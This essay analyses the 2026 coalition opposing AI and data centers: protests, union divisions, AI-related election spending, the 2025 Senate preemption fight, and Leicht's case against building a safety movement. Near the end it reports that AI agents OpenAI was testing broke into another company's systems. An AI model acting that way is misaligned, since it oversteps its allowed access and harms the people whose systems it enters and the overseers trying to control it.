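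The protests crossed party lines. Ivan DelSol, who helped lead the one in Imperial County, leans left and objected to using scarce fresh water for AI. Eva Cardona, who organized the one in Tyler, calls herself a "political nomad" and told Reuters that unregulated AI alarmed her, so her concern went beyond one building. The Lexington Institute, a pro-market think tank with little sympathy for the protest, even disputes that Humans First is conservative. Its evidence is thin (one demonstrator briefly chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a Democratic candidate's T-shirt), but it suggests that the crowd in Charles Town included people from outside the old Tea Party.

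This alliance held together partly because it asked for little. Kremer and some of the other organizers told Reuters they did not support moratoria like the one in New York. The demands Reuters lists are transparency, protection of local resources and health, community benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and some way to hold developers to their promises. A developer could meet all of these demands and still build every data center it had planned.

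### Disagreements within the opposition

The request for union jobs points to a split in organized labor. Data centers need electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, and construction unions such as the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers have generally welcomed the work. National Nurses United, which backed the October walkout for a freeze, and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA are more worried about what the AI run in data centers will do to their members' jobs. All three unions belong to the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation. A data-center moratorium would take work from some of the federation's members now to protect others from losses that may come later. All of them can much more easily support demands for union labor on construction sites and limits on AI in the workplace, which would not slow construction.

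Critics also disagree about whether AI works. Understanding AI notes that some opponents dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype. Such a skeptic might think that chatbots are unreliable products kept going by investors' money, and look forward to the crash. An existential-risk campaigner thinks the products are improving far too quickly. Both can still oppose the same data center, the skeptic because it wastes electricity and the campaigner because it may help train something dangerous.

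Existential-risk campaigners and skeptics find it harder to cooperate when a lab announces that its new model can break into secure computers. The campaigners have about the best recruiting material there is, while the skeptics suspect the announcement is an advertisement. The two groups' policies also differ, because compulsory safety testing of frontier models makes sense only if those models can do something terrible or soon will be able to.

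Workers don't have to take a side on how capable AI is. An illustrator can think that AI images are bad and still lose her income because clients find them good enough. So a coalition about jobs can probably include people from both camps, as long as it doesn't have to take a public position on AI's capabilities.

Water causes a similar problem. It came up more than any other issue in Howell, but Understanding AI argues that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms, and some AI-safety advocates agree. In a coalition, those advocates would have to keep quiet about a claim they believe is exaggerated or correct their allies in public.

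Understanding AI suggests that activists who have stopped a data center in their own neighborhood may lose interest in the larger questions about AI. Upper Sandusky is a partial counterexample, since residents there stayed active after the developer gave up, but their focus remained data centers in Upper Sandusky. Data Center Watch's totals don't help much in determining what groups do after they win, because the total stays the same if one group dissolves and another forms elsewhere.

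### What elections did to the alliance

Groups with different aims can all sign a declaration, but they may back different candidates in a primary. In the March 2026 Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, a progressive challenger to Representative Valerie Foushee, while Public First, a political funding network that wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $1.6 million through one of its funds to help Foushee. Foushee won narrowly, according to Understanding AI and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says she "sailed" to victory. The latter article implies that she kept the seat in November.

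Two months before that primary, 11 advocacy groups complained to the House Democratic leader that the co-chairs of the party's new AI commission, including Foushee, had deep ties to Big Tech, Axios reported. So safety funders were defending a politician whom other critics of the industry considered too close to it.

The funders have the same problem. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Sanders wants Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from AI-linked groups, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). Some progressives are less strict. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would rather none of these funds existed, but since they do, he prefers to have some money on the side of regulation.

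The race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco followed a roughly similar pattern. Public First supported state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. One of his opponents was Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders's partner on the bill to halt data-center construction. Chakrabarti lost in the June primary. With about half the vote counted, he had 15%, against 41% for Wiener and 29% for Connie Chan, a city supervisor, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). In November, Wiener beat Chan, who had labor's support. He led 55% to 44% with 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

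The election was not a clear test of opinion on AI, since Wiener also has a long record on housing and transgender rights. But it put organized labor and California's best-known AI-safety legislator on opposite sides. In his victory statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), Wiener sounded much like Sanders, promising that people rather than massive corporations would decide what works for the country, "including on AI".

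The two camps sometimes support the same candidate. In Manhattan, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI transparency law. The Sanders side also supported him, according to the New York Sun headline *Bernie Sanders's Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate*. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* describes a platform with something for each camp, including independent tests of frontier models, a possible kill switch, and payments to displaced workers funded by a tax on AI. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most votes counted. The industry fund Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, but Lasher was the favorite from the start.

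In the November elections, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future won 41 of 48, many of them in safe seats. Democrats took governorships in Texas, Georgia and Ohio after calling for tougher oversight of data centers and similar infrastructure. The data-center issue may have helped them, since 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Democrats were winning across the country that night, and the advocates who credited the AI issue have an interest in politicians believing it.

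The results could make the cause more partisan. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium on data-center projects, the kind of policy Kremer rejects. A conservative who joined a protest in July may be slower to join one that now looks like support for a Democratic governor. Some Republicans are still skeptics, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor-elect Byron Donalds, who came out for state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Democrats are not united either. When Axios asked the party's possible 2028 presidential candidates about a data-center pause, about half did not respond, and only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed any support for one (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

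### Britain and Europe

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Rogers (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, counts the Dutch town of Zeewolde among the clearest victories. Meta dropped its plan for a very large data center there in 2022, after a local party that opposed it came first in the March council elections. This was before the release of ChatGPT, so the residents can hardly have been part of a movement against AI. They knew Meta for Facebook, and they opposed the data center because of the farmland and electricity it would use.

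British groups have more often focused on AI itself. PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug marched together in London in February 2026. A year earlier, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest a government plan that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Britain has active campaigns of its own, but nothing comparable to America's hundreds of local data-center groups.

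### How the four criteria come out

Sustained action is the criterion closest to being met, at least for data centers. Their opponents have campaigned for more than a year through zoning hearings, signature drives and elections, and have changed what companies can build. The other constituencies have mostly worked through lawsuits, contracts and occasional marches. It is too early to tell whether the existential-risk groups and Irreplaceable meet this criterion.

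Lasting links exist mainly within constituencies. For example, Conserve Ohio provides legal help to a town, and Public First has paid for campaigns in several states. The links across constituencies are the joint declaration, the October walkout and some shared speakers. These could become durable, but they have not yet kept the partners from backing opposing candidates.

People mobilizing over AI show little sign of a shared identity and have no common name for themselves. Kremer compares her campaign to the Tea Party, the Memphis groups belong to a long fight against environmental racism, and the marchers in San Francisco mostly talked about human extinction.

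The AI industry's owners, rather than the technology, are beginning to emerge as a common target. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, called in November for protection from "AI billionaires". Georgia's Senator Jon Ossoff complained in his victory speech that tech titans build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause extinction, turning the existential-risk argument into a complaint about the rich. But construction unions want the industry's contracts, and Public First takes its money. NDTV Profit describes both Public First and Leading the Future as "unabashed promoters of AI". If an anti-industry movement forms around this target, the best-funded part of the AI-safety side may be among its opponents.

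## What can a broad coalition win that a narrow one cannot?

Some campaigners want existential-risk groups to join a big-tent coalition despite these disagreements, because they think the groups are too weak to win much alone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who campaign mainly about existential risk are few.
2. The AI industry has far more money than they do, and better access to politicians.
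3. Politicians respond to organized constituencies.
4. The constituencies big enough to matter care first about jobs, children, electricity bills and so on.
5. So existential risk will get onto the political agenda only through an alliance with them.

Protest turnout and opinion polls support the claims about small numbers and other priorities. The claim about money is true but incomplete. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal election records to track the two AI funding networks, Leading the Future and Public First. They spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on the Manhattan race that Alex Bores lost. NDTV Profit puts midterm spending at more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and $54 million or more for Leading the Future, so the network that wants stricter rules spent more. The industry's investors and executives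 also give outside these networks. Miller and colleagues report that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

Neither side's spending reliably won races. Public First outspent its rival in the Bores race and lost. A fund linked to Leading the Future put more than $4 million into Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024, and she lost too. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the funders had noticed how unpopular AI was. After the Bores race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid employee protests.

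A friendly White House may help the industry more than any of this. In February 2026 the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate that it opposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. A Republican had written the bill and a state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

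The idea that an alliance is the only way onto the agenda is conjecture, and some evidence goes against it. California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers in 2025 without a mass movement behind them. The leading AI bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It deals with audits, risk transparency and incident reports, which matter much more to the safety field than to the unions. The case for needing allies is much stronger for a pause than for transparency, because a pause would cost the industry far more than an audit, and existential-risk campaigners have not got a pause through any legislature.

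### What the advocates of an alliance expect from it

Alex McCoy leads work with the left at Humans First, the group behind the data-center protests of July 2026. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, that the organized groups that take part will shape the result, and that the law won't address safety advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics. He also thinks persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence. His plan doesn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction. It only requires groups such as nurses and existential-risk campaigners to use some of their political power to help each other.

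John Sherman, a former television and video producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He would start with people's worries about their kids or a nearby data center. His own campaigning began with the fear of extinction, after he read a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone.

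Akshyae Singh, who co-founded The Frame, an eight-week program for people who make videos about AI safety, complains that the field is missing many of the people it should include. Transformer gives examples of people whom AI already affects but who are rare in the field, including women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. Singh, who grew up in India, doubts that a field without people like him would come up with a solution that benefits him. This is a reason to include such people even if doing so wins no votes. But Singh also says he can explain catastrophic risk to his parents, which suggests that at least some people can understand it without starting from AI's present harms.

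Another argument, which dates from the disputes of 2023, is that present-day harms and existential risk have the same source, a few companies that can make decisions affecting everyone with hardly any oversight. On this view, it doesn't matter politically whether AI is a crude text predictor or nearly superintelligent. In the first case, the companies are using talk of the future to excuse the damage they do now, and in the second they are risking everyone's lives without asking. Either way, the critics should want to slow the companies' research and put it under public control, even if they still disagree about the rest.

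This explains how people with opposite views of the technology can share an opponent, but harms with the same source may need different remedies. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power but might also leave more developers racing each other. The shared-power argument works best for measures that restrain companies whichever harm people fear, such as outside audits and whistleblower protections.

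### Do nearer worries lead people to existential risk?

Sherman's plan depends on what could be called the gateway claim: people who join a campaign because of jobs or data centers will come to care about existential risk. Transformer describes existential risk as "the endpoint of what people are already afraid of". For someone worried about work, the steps would be something like:

- AI could take my job.
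- AI could do most people's jobs more cheaply than they can.
- Governments and companies would then no longer need human workers, so strikes would achieve nothing and governments would not depend on taxing wages.
- Institutions that don't need people would have less reason to look after them.
- People might be unable to reverse this, because AI systems would by then be running the economy and the security forces.

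People in AI safety call this gradual disempowerment. It counts as an existential risk, even though no machine has to rebel, because the loss of control would be permanent. Each step in the argument is more speculative than the one before, and a worker may accept the early steps but not the later ones. If she believes only that AI could do most jobs, she might reasonably ask for a guaranteed income. If she accepts the next step, she might worry about living on payments from a government that no longer needs her. Even if she accepts every step, she could still think hostile superintelligence is science fiction, and prefer limits on AI in the workplace to a pause in training.

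Distrust of AI companies leads more directly to a demand that is close to a pause. If a company puts profit first, people have no reason to take its word that a model is safe, so someone else should check the model before release. If nobody knows how to check it reliably, the company should stop until somebody does. But people who distrust the companies may just as easily disbelieve their warnings and conclude that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

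Steve Bannon is an uncertain example of someone taking these steps. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), he had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year when he signed a letter asking the government to vet AI models. He told Axios the letter "takes us next level". His public demands moved from jobs toward control of the technology, but vetting is not a pause, Bannon is a professional political broadcaster, and he may have held both worries from the beginning.

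There is little evidence on whether ordinary recruits who join over a local issue later come to support a pause. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows such recruits and asks them, months later, whether they support a pause and why. The Annenberg panel comes closest, and its results are evidence against such a shift, since pessimism about AI did not rise along with opposition to data centers. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that people can hold several worries about AI together, but not that one worry leads to another.

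Politicians broadened their message during 2026, and NDTV Profit reports that election debate expanded from data centers to inequality and broad dangers to society. But AI systems were also breaking into real companies' computers that year, which could have alarmed voters even without local disputes over zoning. PauseAI's rush of new volunteers in September came in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence, so the clearest burst of recruitment to an existential-risk group followed a direct appeal about that risk. For now, the gateway claim is a plausible guess. PauseAI could test it with a simple survey that asks volunteers why they joined and asks again six months later, including those who have left.

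### The Senate vote of July 2025

A coalition can win things even if nobody who joins over one AI issue goes on to take up the others. The best example is a fight over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

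The moratorium's opponents had very different reasons. Opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee circulated a list called *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Teamsters union objected that the measure would hurt workers and give special treatment to a select few. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, defended the constitutional role of state legislatures. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and also complained about states' rights and the seizure of private land.

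Some of the opposition to the AI moratorium was about broadband. Senate rules restrict budget bills to fiscal matters, so Senator Ted Cruz, who was steering the measure, tied it to federal money for AI and internet access. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how this backfired when advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, as well as the $500 million set aside for AI. This gave even governors with no opinion about AI a good reason to object.

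Safety groups did a lot of the organizing against the moratorium, mostly using other groups' arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, helped run a petition that had more than 25,000 signatures by early June, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). It and Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI risks, were also listed at the top of a coalition letter led by Common Sense Media. The letter closed with an appeal to protect families, children and creators. Americans for Responsible Innovation also offered to connect reporters with "parent survivors" who opposed the moratorium.

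In the last few days, the outcome depended on Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has laws protecting children and musicians from AI. She agreed with Cruz on a weaker version of the measure. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and people's images and likenesses, but only if those laws placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, quickly produced an analysis suggesting that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups got it to Senate leaders. Meanwhile, Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were reportedly calling her office. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

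The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. Republicans held enough seats to pass the measure without any Democrats, and Cruz voted to remove it only after he had lost. People also disagree about who deserves the credit. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists gave it entirely to Bannon and Davis, according to a Verge article that TechYes reposted. Davis claimed in the article that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives safety groups a lot of the credit. Perhaps the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to back out and Bannon's audience gave her an incentive, in which case neither might have been enough alone.

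California and New York enacted their frontier transparency laws after this vote, and the original measure would have stopped them from enforcing those laws. A broad coalition was therefore needed to keep the laws possible, even though it wasn't needed to pass them.

### Did it matter that the opposition looked spontaneous?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht draws almost the opposite lesson from the vote. He thinks the opposition succeeded because politicians believed it was genuine. On his account, a politician doesn't care much about the votes of 5,000 protesters, but treats the protesters as a sample of a much larger public mood. If she finds out that a funder assembled them, she learns very little about that mood. Had safety groups spent the previous year building a populist movement on the right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed every phone call as the work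 of those groups. Leicht adds that PauseAI's part in the campaign was too small, next to Bannon's, for anyone to discredit the opposition by pointing to it.

The obvious reply is that the opposition was openly organized. Safety groups ran the petition and signed at the top of the letters, and 99 senators still voted their way. Leicht could answer that these groups gathered people who already objected, whereas a movement-builder tries to create new objectors. He praises Encode as a model and wants more groups that each represent a narrow constituency. The vote fits his preference at least as well as McCoy's, because the Teamsters and the Heritage Foundation worked together on one measure without forming anything permanent.

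Conditions in 2026 were closer to what Leicht warned against. Public First openly spent tens of millions of dollars, and Protos traced Irreplaceable to a safety nonprofit. But politicians showed little sign of discounting public anger as a result. By November they also had an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so they didn't need to infer the public mood from crowds. Leicht's worry probably applies more to demands on which polls are ambiguous, such as the length of a pause and the conditions for ending it.

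### Preemption since the vote

Another attempt at preemption also failed. In November 2025, supporters tried to attach it to a defense bill that Congress had to pass, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. More than 250 organizations, including the screen actors' union and Friends of the Earth, signed a letter against the idea, according to Demand Progress' *250 orgs to Congress*.

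The industry's allies then turned to the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the moves. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The coalition had beaten a bill in the Senate, but these executive actions gave it no equivalent vote to win.

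Congress has moved from debating whether to override state AI laws to debating which ones to override. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

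The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would not affect state laws that protect minors or regulate businesses that use AI. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

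### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

Each additional member usually makes it easier for a coalition to assemble a majority against something and harder to write a law that everyone will back. To oppose the 2025 moratorium, each group only had to think it worse than the existing situation. The Teamsters didn't need a view on superintelligence, and Encode didn't need one on the Constitution. To pass a law, the groups would all have to prefer the same text to the existing situation. If five groups would each accept half of all possible bills, and their preferences were unrelated, only 1 bill in 32 would suit all five. Real groups' preferences overlap more than that, and a bill can survive losing a supporter or two.

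Groups can get around this by trading. A bill can include audits for the safety groups and chatbot rules for the parents. But opponents can use trades to split a coalition. The June draft offered safety advocates some of the audits they wanted in exchange for giving up state laws that unions and consumer groups cared about. The original FRONTIER Act did nearly the reverse. It would have let parents keep their state laws but prevented safety advocates from getting stricter rules for developers from the states. A parents' group that has secured its exemption has less reason to keep fighting.

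The American system adds to the difficulty. NDTV Profit points out that a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so opponents can stop or dilute a law much more easily than advocates can pass one. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans, and Trahan may already have lost her one Republican supporter because of her changes. These obstacles helped the coalition's side in 2025 because it was defending the status quo, but from January they will help Leading the Future, which may only need to delay bills.

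The coalition's groups could avoid some of this by backing separate bills. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and to let states protect consumers, workers and children. Safety groups could then lobby Congress for a law on frontier AI while unions and parents lobbied their state legislatures. Bills are also easier to pass in the states. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 although the industry asked the governor to veto it, and Democrats have just won full control of six more states. But a state can't negotiate with China, so a pause that depends on other countries halting would still need the federal government.

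## How can a broad coalition dilute or replace the original demand?

The compromises that let a coalition write a law can also make its founders lose their original demand. Dilution happens when that demand becomes vaguer or loses priority as the coalition adds others. Capture happens when people with different aims take control of what the movement does. Neither requires bad faith, since a series of decisions that each seemed sensible at the time can take a coalition far from its original demand.

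### How the drift happens

Recruits bring their own priorities. If 200 people who want a pause recruit 800 who are angry about electricity bills, and the group then elects its leaders, the newcomers have four-fifths of the votes. jasmi.news predicts that most people who protest about AI or regulate it from now on will care less about AI itself than about how it affects their existing beliefs and agendas. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstand the situation.

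Speakers and partner groups also affect what outsiders think a campaign is about. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centers until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Sanders talked about existential risk at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to problems such as deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. The article predicts that she will succeed Sanders as leader of the populist left and raises the question of whether safety concerns will remain when she does.

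A movement's founders can change its tone themselves. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* appeals first to the principle that everyone should have a part in decisions that bind everyone. Not opening with extinction risk is probably sound advice about persuasion, given how little the topic moved readers in Social Change Lab's trial. But some people who join because of that principle will never hear about extinction risk. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* criticizes leading safety figures for also commenting publicly on housing, geopolitics and campus culture, which it considers a mistake for people who think almost everything else depends on surviving AI.

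When a coalition is broad, journalists and opponents apply one label to everyone in it. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, treats "the anti-AI coalition" as a single actor that keeps looking for new arguments to slow AI down. The letter expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but still groups them with everyone else. When protesters rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March, low-quality AI-generated coverage showed a woman with a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, according to Transformer. A politician who saw only that picture might reasonably offer a jobs program instead of addressing the AI race.

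*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the word "AI" invites confusion because it doesn't refer to a well-defined class of things. The paper describes protest posters that feature killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. It concludes that if AI isn't a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. That goes too far, because a law doesn't have to cover everything people call AI. The FRONTIER Act, for example, picks out developers by how much computing they use for training. But legislators who see a crowd carrying all those posters get little help in deciding which systems to regulate.

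Leaders have their own reasons to drift from the original demand, because some other issues produce visible wins. An organizer who stops a data center can give donors a date, an address and a dollar figure, but she can't show them a lower chance of extinction. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods. Campaigners for a pause had no comparable list of wins. An organizer could therefore spend most of her year on zoning even if she believed superintelligence was the bigger danger.

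Finally, legislators who face several demands from the same angry public have good reason to grant the one that burdens the industry least. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Donald Trump as embracing some regulation by March 2026, with nods to child safety and electricity rates, while still aiming for American dominance in AI. These are real concessions to parents and people with high electricity bills, but neither slows frontier training. A data-center moratorium burdens the industry more, but it can also take the place of regulating the models themselves, as the title of Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* suggests.

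Companies can also try to influence which demand wins by funding its supporters. Transformer reports that some child-safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realized that OpenAI was funding it. A frontier developer would presumably rather face rules on children's chatbots than limits on training, so it has reason to fund people who ask for those rules, even if they are sincere.

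### Leicht's argument against building a movement

Leicht put several of these mechanisms together in September 2025, when street protest about AI was still small. The argument in Leicht's essay goes roughly like this:

1. The case for existential risk is too complicated to draw a crowd by itself, so a popular movement has to draw on feelings people already have about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies.
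2. Members commit to specific requests and judge the movement by whether it gets them. If leaders change the requests, members may feel betrayed and the group may split.
3. Useful safety policy has to keep changing, because the technology changes and nobody knows yet which policies will work in the end.
4. Members can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, so leaders have no agreed measure with which to justify a new request.
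5. The movement therefore either clings to outdated requests or drifts toward nearby populist causes that are easier to explain and pursue.

Leicht's examples for the third step are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He thinks a movement built around either would now be defending an unworkable policy. The right policy also depends on things that change from year to year, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them.

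For the fourth step, he compares AI with road safety. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits and still show that they are pursuing the same goal. AI has no such count, and some apparent victories could make matters worse. For example, companies barred from releasing their most advanced models may keep using them internally.

Drift from the original demand would also weaken any influence the movement had on legislators. Policy groups would want to promise a senator that the movement will reward her for passing a particular safety bill. If the members mostly care about something else, that promise is hard to believe, and she can satisfy them more easily with a different bill.

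The third step seems weaker for some demands than for others. When training methods change, a computing threshold goes out of date, but the demand "don't build superintelligence" doesn't. Lawyers and engineers would have to keep revising the legal definition, and members could leave that to them, much as people who want a clean river leave the chemical limits to chemists. Leicht could reply that the details are where a legislator would substitute an easier concession, and that members who don't follow the details wouldn't notice.

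Leicht also claims that building a movement would discredit existing support, the lesson he drew from the Senate vote on preemption. He adds that senior Trump administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major funders.

### What 2026 did to his premises

Events in 2026 support Leicht's prediction about priorities. Transformer calls traditional AI safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition and quotes Leicht's explanation that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. The Sanders bill does not define "safe" or "effective" and contains no plan for reaching an international treaty.

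The bill's text does mention existential risk, however. In a discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to one of his later essays, a commenter pointed to a clause that would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries that lack laws protecting humanity from "existential risks", along with laws protecting workers and the environment. But the bill has gained relatively little traction in Congress, according to Brookings. Sponsors can include almost anything in a bill that nobody expects to pass, so the clause is weak evidence of what would survive a real negotiation.

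His essay also assumed that safety advocates would start a movement. That premise has held up less well, since hundreds of data-center groups formed mostly without them. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that the populist movement "is happening regardless" and that reformers should use it. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* similarly recommends getting involved to steer it.

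In his answer, which appears with the reply, Leicht concedes that the movement will happen either way, but he now objects to attaching the issue of existential risk to it. He thinks safety advocates could be strong enough to help popularize the movement and harm their own cause, but too weak to make it adopt costly and precise policies. His critic finds it odd to fear that advocates have exactly enough power to mess things up, and thinks that if they have little sway, a call to "stop AI" would probably have spread without them.

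This range of influence doesn't seem as narrow as the critic suggests. Helping to fill a rally or getting a clause into a symbolic bill takes far less power than getting a verified agreement with China, and most campaign groups probably fall somewhere in between. But the critic is right that if the movement would have asked for a crude pause anyway, safety advocates who join it are not to blame for the request. They may still suffer from the association.

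In the later essay, "Press Play To Continue", Leicht expects a broad coalition to get a "second best" pause that applies only to the United States and lacks export controls or limits on the models companies use internally. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, he explains how worries about jobs could produce such a result. If unemployment reached 10%, he says, people would want to stop AI systems from "being everywhere". A government could satisfy them by restricting deployment while the laboratories kept building better models for internal use. He does see some promise in a modest, coordinated slowdown.

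*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that the national security establishment would strongly oppose a pause by America alone, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht thinks this is implausible because the movement would have to be powerful enough to force a pause through Congress but not powerful enough to stop officials from delaying it for months or years while they negotiate.

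Leicht's claim that existential risk is invisible needs some revision, because people can now see some of the danger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Leicht mentions the incident to ChinaTalk as a case of lost control over internally deployed models. But people still can't easily tell whether the danger is decreasing, because a year without such incidents might be due to better controls, luck or concealment. Compulsory incident reports, like those in the FRONTIER Act, might eventually give campaigners a rough equivalent of the road-death count.

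Opponents now have the kind of material Leicht worried could discredit the movement's support. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses organizations of surveying the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. But politicians have shown little sign of acting on such charges so far, perhaps because independent polls find the same dislike of AI.

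### Alliances that depend on a vague word

A coalition can also lose its demand because its members never agreed on what the demand was. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "conflationary alliance" for this in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he asked people he met, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness", usually talking to each for one to three hours. He remembers about 30 conversations and 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and sensing where one's body is. No answer came from more than about three people. Most were surprised when he told them what others had said.

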